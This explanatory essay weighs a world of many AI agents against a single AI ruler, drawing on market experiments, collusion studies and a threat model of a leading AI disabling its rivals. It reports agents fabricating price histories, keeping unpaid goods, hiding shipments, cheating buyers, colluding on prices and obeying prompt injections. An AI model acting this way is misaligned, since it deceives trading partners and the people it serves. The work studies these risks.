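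They add that people might keep some influence even if most of the AIs are not aligned, by joining coalitions as small states do in international politics. An AI that needs partners against a rival might offer people something in return. AIs could also form a coalition against people, as Thane Ruthenis discusses in a post listed in Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*. The argument also assumes that the 1,000 AIs remain separate and that none conquers or absorbs the rest.

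If each of 1,000 AI agents independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, about 100 will be. Whether that is enough depends on the share needed to protect people. If 5 per cent is enough, people are almost certain to be safe. If it takes 20 per cent, they are almost certain not to be, and a single AI ruler with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned would be better.

The agents' alignment is also unlikely to be independent if developers train them on similar data with similar methods. One faulty technique could then misalign most of them. Weitzman's divisor here gives the *effective number* of independent draws, a measure that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits to work by Kish in 1965. With *n* = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, it is

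1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

The aligned share of the 1,000 agents would therefore be as uncertain as the share among two independent ones. If all 1,000 draws are independent, the share will nearly always be between 8 and 12 per cent. With an effective number of two independent agents, it could easily be close to zero or well over half.

The effective number doesn't settle how many allies people would have, because different kinds of dependence can produce the same ρ. In one hypothetical world, each agent has a 71 per cent chance of inheriting its alignment from a shared training method and otherwise gets its own independent draw. If the shared method fails, which happens nine times in ten, about 3 per cent of the agents are still aligned. If it works, about 74 per cent are. In a second hypothetical world, a coin toss decides whether all the agents are copies of a single system or are entirely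 independent. Both worlds have a ρ of 0.5, but people's chances in them are very different:

| | At least one ally | At least 5% allies | At least 20% allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 independent agents | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 agents, partly shared training | almost 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 agents, copies or independent by coin toss | 55% | 55% | 5% |

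If people need 5 per cent of the agents on their side, 1,000 agents with partly shared training are no better than one ruler. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore works best if a few allies can protect everyone, and if at least some agents are trained in ways that don't give them the same faults as the others.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give a similar warning about panels of AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They use the effective number to measure how much information a panel loses when its members share errors, but note that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. In one of their tests, the errors of three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, though errors in judging answers are only indirect evidence about whether models share goals.

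Making the agents more varied would reduce ρ, but it could reduce the chance that any one of them is aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it would be harder to align many different kinds of AI with one strategy. A developer building a single system could also put all its testing into that system. If this raised the system's chance of being aligned from 10 to 60 per cent, the comparison would be very different from one that assumes 10 per cent on both sides.

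Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main worry about their own argument is lasting conflict. Even if many of the AIs are aligned, a long war between them and the others could kill bystanders. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why the AIs might fail to negotiate, even though war harms both sides. Each side can gain by misrepresenting its strength and what it would concede, and neither can trust the other to keep a deal once the other would benefit from breaking it. If a weaker AI hands over resources to avoid an attack, the stronger one may become better able to attack later.

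A world of many AIs also risks conflict every year, while relying on a single AI ruler is a one-time gamble, provided that an aligned ruler stays aligned. If many AIs bring a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys humanity, humanity's chance of surviving 230 years is slightly below 10 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance takes about 2,300 years to fall as low. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of conflict could make the single gamble safer, but on balance prefer a world with many AIs.

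## How well AI agents trade in experiments

The case for a market of agents depends on the agents trading competently, which means finding good offers, comparing them and refusing to be cheated. Since 2025 researchers have tested this by giving AI agents shopping lists, shops to run and sometimes real money.

### Shopping among many sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents buy from agents for contractors or Mexican restaurants. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each experiment ran five times. A customer might want a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. An order that meets all her requirements is worth twice its average price to her, and any other order is worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average and she pays $10, she gains $12 if the restaurant meets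 her requirements but loses $10 if it has no live music.

When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches and page through the results. Even then, the leading commercial models beat a hypothetical shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about seating or music.

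The agents made worse purchases when they had more options. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases.

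One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10-fold to 30-fold, although it was 4.5-fold in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors. The customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if all are equally good, but if they differ, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. A market's operator could remove this advantage by collecting all offers before showing any, as electricity auctions do.

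Some businesses also put false or manipulative claims in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about rivals. Gemini was less reliable against *prompt injection* (text disguised as an instruction to the agent) that claimed the FBI was investigating the other restaurants. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to a business that used prompt injection. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two small models. The figures describe agents from autumn 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of them.

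### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never find out whether the old one only needed a new seal. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with agents running on GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025. Each of four buyers has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the four sellers can tell which. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

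In fifty one-off markets with no further rules, sellers without a stated goal asked on average for 5 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one. They planned to give everyone the small treatment but charge for the big one. Buyers would have paid 8 for a 50% chance of receiving 10, an average loss of 3, and none bought. Without further rules, buyers took part only when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise both sides' total payoff, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. When sellers were required to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part, though many sellers still overcharged.

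In other markets the same eight agents met for 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices and most buyers began to trade, but the cheating continued. The economists Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran the same game with people in 2011, except that human sellers could also earn 1.6 by staying out. In the markets compared here, buyers could not recognise a seller from an earlier round or check which treatment they had received.

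| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Big problems given the small treatment | 73% | almost 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

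People cheated often, but GPT-5.1 came closer to always or never cheating, and one sentence in its instructions was enough to switch it between the two. AI buyers also concentrated their purchases on one seller much more than people did.

The buyers paid attention to prices but not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. In another version, buyers could see which treatment they received, and sellers had to charge the matching price. In the one-off markets, sellers without a stated goal charged 4 for a small treatment and 7 for a big one, so they earned 2 on the small one and only 1 on the big one. A careful buyer would have expected to get the small treatment every time. Buying on those terms is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying out, but every buyer accepted.

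Erlei and Meub also report that the AI markets without a stated goal captured 47 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 13 per cent for people. This comparison is unreliable. A market can capture at most 32 per cent if half the problems are big and sellers leave almost all of the big ones unsolved, but the published prices and profits imply that about 63 per cent of the AI buyers who traded had small problems. The captured share was 78 per cent when buyers could recognise sellers and 9 per cent when they could see the treatment. But the implied proportion of small problems also differed, from about 73 per cent when buyers could recognise sellers to 40 per cent when they could see the treatment. Much of the apparent effect of these rules therefore comes from how many buyers had small problems.

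### Warranties against false claims

Liability kept buyers trading in Erlei and Meub's market, but someone has to enforce it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested seller deposits as a substitute. They ran each version of their market five times, with ten sellers and ten buyers trading for ten rounds, all using the now superseded GPT-4o. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to the buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2, sold for $3 and were worth $4. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, while passing off low quality as high earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

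In one version, only public ratings discouraged fakes. In the other, sellers could also attach a *warrant*, an $8 deposit on goods advertised as high quality. A buyer who found that the goods were fake could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of warranted fakes, a warranted fake earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, so selling honestly earns more when *p* is above one-quarter.

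| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Total sales | 357 | 462 |

The two sides' combined gain rose by 55 per cent. Warrants had less effect when Lei and colleagues told sellers that a price war was under way. In that case, the average number of fakes was 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without.

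Bad ratings did not reduce sales in this experiment, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, including goods from sellers with poor records. The experiment therefore does not show that ratings fail. The warrants also had a loophole, since a seller could sell a fake without one and keep the full $6. Few GPT-4o sellers did this, but sellers running on a more strategic model might.

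### What happens to people with weaker agents

Unlike these simulations, the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used goods that people owned. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated with each other for a week without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

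Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market without telling participants how they differed. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one. Newer models have since replaced both. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

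The people with weaker agents did not appear to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, some may well have noticed a difference. But they could compare their results side by side, while someone with a weak agent in an ordinary market would see only one set. Telling agents to negotiate aggressively also had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

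The participants were volunteers from one AI company, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Most of the price comparisons also come from copies of the market in which nobody had to hand anything over.

When a Haiku buyer overpays, the seller gains what the buyer loses. The price gap therefore mainly redistributes money rather than misallocating goods, though both sides lose when a weaker agent fails to make a deal that would have benefited them. If richer people buy better agents, each trade could slightly widen the gap between rich and poor. A planner that served everyone with the same system would avoid this effect, although its operators could still favour some people.

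### Running a business

Making a profit over a long period is harder than negotiating over a bicycle. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small business from its office. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), another AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. The store in the article's title had no customers and was losing money quickly in September 2026.

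AI agents do much better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering its own stock and dealing with hostile suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance in September 2026, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. When the last three competed at one location, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games.

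All three models made some of their money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. They did not fix prices together, although models in an earlier round had, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The score counts only the money in the agent's account, so cheating a supplier can raise it, and an owner who cared only about profit might be satisfied with an agent that did so.

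The newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It suspected that its trading partners were fake and that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect suspicion of the test more than a lack of business skill.

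A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real customers and money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business, but made no sales. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. Three days is very little time for a new firm to make a profit, and the rules banned contacting strangers to find customers. But the test gives no evidence yet that success with a simulated vending machine carries over to a real business.

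### Payments between agents in one system

A single planner could also use prices to coordinate its own agents. In *Economy of Minds*, each agent has a fixed bid. At every step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation compete, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If an agent bids 3 and its step earns a reward of 5, it keeps 2, and the previous agent gets 3 for setting up that step. The system replaces bankrupt agents with altered versions and adds slightly changed copies of rich ones.

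The mathematics score of 57.0 per cent came from the economy's best run. Its average was 43.9 per cent, lower than the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent using the same small, superseded model, Llama 3.1 8B. The single agent had no limits on its role or answer length, whereas each agent in the economy could do only part of the task.

The system did better on questions about company accounts, which also show what the prices contribute.

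| Method | Average score, company accounts |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacements for bankrupt agents | 26.0% |
| Several agents debating | 50.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

Most of the benefit came from replacing bad agents and copying good ones, while the auctions added 4.5 points. The system's average score was only 2.5 points higher than debate's. In another test, an agent with access to every tool competed with specialists that had one tool each. The specialists multiplied, while the generalist was soon back to a single copy.

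*Economy of Minds* did not compare its market with any system in which a central agent assigned the work. Its experiments therefore show that payments can organise a group of limited agents, but not that they do so better than a central planner would.

### Whether the welfare figures can be trusted

In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found serious errors in their own market simulation. An AI seller offered hotel rooms with extras such as breakfast to 30 imaginary buyers, each represented by an AI agent. Zhu and Chang tested two rules, one against discussing a buyer's budget and one against forcing extras into the basic price. The rules seemed to raise average welfare by 87, 35 and 29 units with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

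But the markets with rules also let buyers choose extras one by one, while those without rules made them take or leave a whole bundle. When Zhu and Chang gave all buyers the same choice, the effects became +7, −14 and +24. The four largest gains with the biggest model had averaged 229 units, but when Zhu and Chang reran those cases three times, the average fell to 38, and the range of uncertainty included zero.

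In a very small test, with only three buyer profiles, a seller told to press hard for profit earned 34 units, while an ordinary "self-interested" seller earned 58. If agents don't respond to incentives as their instructions imply, a simulation can't show how profit-seeking sellers would react to a new rule.

Zhu and Chang replaced the AI seller with two simple programs to test how much the seller's behaviour matters. The first maximised profit and already sold each buyer the most valuable combination of extras. With this seller, the two rules gave buyers 44 units but took 68.5 from the seller, so total welfare fell by 24.5. The second program forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. With this seller, the same rules also gave buyers 44 units, but total welfare rose by 18.7. Buyers' gains alone therefore could not show whether the rules had raised total welfare.

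Zhu and Chang therefore propose four checks. Agents should respond to the incentives they are given, the markets being compared should differ only in the rule under test, results should hold up when the experiment is repeated, and the accounts should cover both buyers and sellers. Their evidence comes from one hotel market and fairly small models, so it does not show that newer models would fail these checks.

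The price gap in Project Deal is the most reliable of these findings. Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same items, so the result doesn't depend on a welfare calculation. The preference for first offers is also reliable as a description of the 2025 models, because it only requires counting which offers they accepted. So is the finding that GPT-5.1 sellers cheated, but Erlei and Meub's figures for gains from trade are not reliable, because the buyers' problems differed between the markets.

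The welfare results from *Magentic Marketplace* are incomplete because they leave out the businesses' profits. The total for customers doesn't distinguish between overpaying for the right meal, which transfers money to the restaurant, and getting the wrong meal, which is a loss with no matching gain for anyone else.

The fall in fakes under warrants was large compared with the variation between runs. It is less clear that warrants would work on sellers who seek only profit, because the GPT-4o sellers do not seem to have done so. In the market with only ratings, faking was always the most profitable choice, yet only about 13 per cent of the goods they sold were fakes.

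## How a market of agents can shrink to a few

Sellers that pursue profit more consistently than those GPT-4o agents did may find they can earn more if they all charge high prices than if they sell fakes. Competition is supposed to prevent this by letting buyers go elsewhere. Having many independent parties is also supposed to limit the damage when one system goes wrong. Both protections weaken if sellers stop competing, if a few companies come to own most of the market, or if the most advanced AI system disables its rivals.

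### How programs learn to keep prices high

Economists speak of *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn it by trial and error. Two programs set prices for rival firms, each choosing from 15 possible prices. They used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In each period, a program did three things:

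1. It chose a price, at first purely at random, and observed its profit.
2. It moved the table entry for that choice part of the way towards a new estimate, which was the profit just earned plus 95 per cent of the value of the best option in the next situation.
3. It made random choices slightly less often from then on, and otherwise chose the price with the highest entry.

The second step makes a program take account of how its rival reacts. Suppose two data centres each earn €10,000 a night at a high price and €6,000 at a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns €14,000 that night. But if the rival responds by cutting its price, and both stay low for two nights before going back up, the undercutter earns €26,000 over the three nights instead of €30,000. The program's table entry for undercutting falls, and it learns to keep its price high.

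Once their behaviour had settled, two pricing programs captured 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competing firms. Three programs captured 64 per cent, and four 56 per cent. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of the two programs to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut, priced almost competitively.

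Economists disagree about why such programs collude. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that the programs experiment too little and that making them experiment more lowers prices. The programs in the 2020 experiment also learned slowly. At mid-range settings they needed 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,000 years if prices changed daily.

Language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments, begun in late 2023, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices from the last 100 periods, left notes for its next turn, and was told to maximise long-run profit. When the instructions only repeated this goal, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions also mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells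 more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so the aim of avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.

### Experiments with different models and more sellers

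Real competitors may use different models, which might make it harder for them to settle on a high price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this in September 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The models were set to reason as little as possible. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05.

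| The four sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The Claude sellers charged over 40 per cent more than the competitive price. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that they lost customers and earned less than they would have by competing. High prices also cause misallocation. This market loses about 2 per cent of potential sales at the competitive price and 24 per cent at the monopoly price, and most of those lost buyers would have paid more than the product cost to make.

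Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped adjusting them, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price. The market with one seller of each kind had prices close to the competitive level. This is the best supported effect of mixing, and the others could be due to chance because Lee compared so many combinations.

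Unlike the Q-learning programs, these sellers rarely cut their prices when a rival undercut them. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers did so only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers took advantage by pricing slightly below Gemini, and earned more. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that raised prices would therefore find one that gained relatively little. Since the leaders rarely retaliated, their high prices may owe more to inertia than to strategy, and a bolder new seller might be able to force them down. In *The economics of agents*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects collusion between agents to be hard for the law to stop but unstable, with some prices climbing for a while and then suddenly dropping.

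Other differences between sellers lower prices more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026) ran markets with versions of DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
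| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |

A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues think the result on data supports the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. That case targeted the sharing of information between competitors. But in *Agent Bazaar*, agents undercut each other more when they saw more prices, so hiding prices may prevent collusion in some markets without helping in others.

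The way a firm connects a model to the market can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each period could keep prices well above cost. Other agents received only a summary of past results and chose, every 25 periods, how often to charge each price. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

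Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban in the agents' instructions did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that such instructions did affect GPT-5-mini. Competition law is also poorly suited to the problem, because it generally applies only when there is an agreement to collude.

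Assad and colleagues, whose study Lee cites, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This suggests that the danger depends more on the number of sellers than on the total number of agents. The imagined region has half a million household agents but only one wind farm and two gas-fired power stations. Buyers' agents could still help by comparing more offers. Hadfield and Koh also mention a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down.

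### Economies of scale and control of the marketplace

Colluding firms remain separate, so a regulator can still try to make them compete, but economies of scale can reduce the number of firms. If training a model costs €1 billion, a company with 100 million users has to recover €10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover €100. The larger company also sees more of what users ask for and where its agents fail, which can help it improve its next model.

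A large company may also buy its suppliers. If the region's biggest cloud company bought both gas-fired power stations, rival data centres would depend on a competitor for electricity on windless evenings. The purchase might still improve efficiency. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI can make central ownership more productive where coordination is valuable enough, but the model doesn't include what customers lose when they have no other supplier.

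Control of the marketplace may matter more than ownership of the firms that trade in it. In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab predicts billions or trillions of agents, and the article sees the main business opportunity in the marketplaces, protocols and services those agents will need. Raskar leads Project NANDA, which is trying to keep the network of agents open before a few corporations gain control of it. A marketplace's owner can decide which sellers the agents see, what fees they pay and who may trade at all. If buyers' agents usually accept the first offer they receive, as they did in *Magentic Marketplace*, the power to decide which offer arrives first is very valuable.

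A platform's owner and its sellers may harm consumers without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

Agents might also concentrate demand by choosing well. In a note that Cowen published in October 2026, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked whether rational agents would all settle on the same product or would learn what each person likes and spread purchases more widely. The answer may depend on the product, because everyone wants much the same thing from an hour of computing time but not from a restaurant. In either case, Collison expects agents to reward firms with better products, provided that the agents really act in the consumer's interest.

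Falling prices for AI are a reason to worry less about concentration, but they mainly increase the number of people who use agents. A few companies could still decide how all those agents behave. Raskar compares the present to the era of mainframe computers and expects cheaper computing to put AI in many more hands, as personal computers did for computing. Small firms can already afford AI. Lee paid list prices of 5 cents (GPT-5 nano) to $1 (Claude Haiku 4.5) for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the models read.

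Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do more to spread authority. If a household's agent runs on its own copy of DeepSeek-R1, the developer can't change the agent's behaviour overnight or cut it off. The household still needs a computer powerful enough to run the model, and may still have to trade in somebody else's marketplace.

### When the leader attacks its rivals

A sufficiently advanced AI system might remove its competitors by force. That would undo Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for having many AIs, and they modelled how it could happen. In the simplest version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts to develop before the other. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defence, and otherwise fails. The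 result depends on three lengths of time:

- *Lag time* is how long after the first system the second one starts to develop.
- *Attack time* is how long a fully developed system needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long a fully developed system needs to plan and carry out a defence.

The model assumes that both systems take equally long to develop, so that period cancels out. The first system therefore prevails if

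attack time < lag time + defence time.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve. In one example, if the unit is days, the attack takes 30 days on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the rival finishes its defence 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that gap is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader wins only if the gap is at least 2.75 standard deviations smaller than average, which has a chance of about 0.3 per cent. In a second example, the attack takes 6 days, the lag is 60 and the defence takes 3, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. The attack now comes 57 days before the defence is ready, on average, and the leader is almost certain to win.

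These examples show how the model works but are not forecasts, because their results depend on very small standard deviations for events that have never happened. If the standard deviations for the attack and the lag in the first example were 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. Shortening the average attack from 30 days to 20, with the original standard deviations, would also raise the leader's chance, to about 32 per cent.

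Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, based on cybersecurity research. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly every weakness. A defender with enough resources may manage that, so the advantage could shift towards the defender as both sides invest more.

In later versions of the model, the systems choose whether to attack. Suppose a leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. A 90 per cent chance against a single rival is enough. But if it faces five rivals and has an independent 90 per cent chance against each, it has only a 59 per cent chance of defeating them all. A system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has a further reason to defend itself first. Rivals can also make a failed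 attack more costly by threatening to retaliate or to stop trading with the attacker.

The model leaves out bargaining and repeated rounds of conflict, and its attacks either succeed completely or fail. It also assumes that all systems develop, attack and defend at the same speed, although an aligned system might be slower because it has to respect more constraints. If the outcome depends on relative strength, how each system's progress changes over time also matters. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to reach a point at which progress speeds up, then three more to become a strong superintelligence. The project reaches that level three months before its rival's progress begins to speed up.

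In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge expects many AIs rather than one, for reasons that include narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on hardware and diminishing returns to intelligence. In the model, narrow gaps mean a short lag, which protects the rivals unless attacks are faster than defences.

The model also leaves out people, who could decide not to build power-seeking systems, or could find and disable them before any attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this makes one of their remedies, encouraging more AI projects, doubtful. More projects would shorten the lag between the leader and the next system, but would also make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems and to detect every one that someone builds.

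## Crashes, shared errors and single points of failure

Many AI systems can fail together even if none of them attacks its rivals. One system's failure can trigger the next, or many systems can share a fault from the start. Under central planning, a single wrong order can reach everyone at once. Stock markets have the longest record of automated traders triggering reactions in each other, because programs have done much of the trading there for decades.

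### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the regulators, the trigger was a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which began at 2.32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program designed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. The sale took about twenty minutes, while one of similar size within the previous twelve months had taken more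 than five hours.

The program sold more as trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts very briefly and keep their total holdings small. They soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. If ordinary trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, for example, the fund's program sells 9% of that, or 900. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute, even though no new buyers want to own them. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

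FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2.45 p.m. the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors selling to reduce their holdings, including the fund, had sold about 80,000 in total, while investors who wanted to keep what they bought had bought about 50,000. The fund was therefore the largest single cause of the imbalance, but it made less than half of the sales. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling either shares or SPY, a fund that holds the same shares as the index. Within four and a half minutes the E-mini had lost 5 per cent and SPY 6 per cent.

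At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling on the same instructions until about 2:51, while prices were rising fast, but it did little harm once there were enough buyers.

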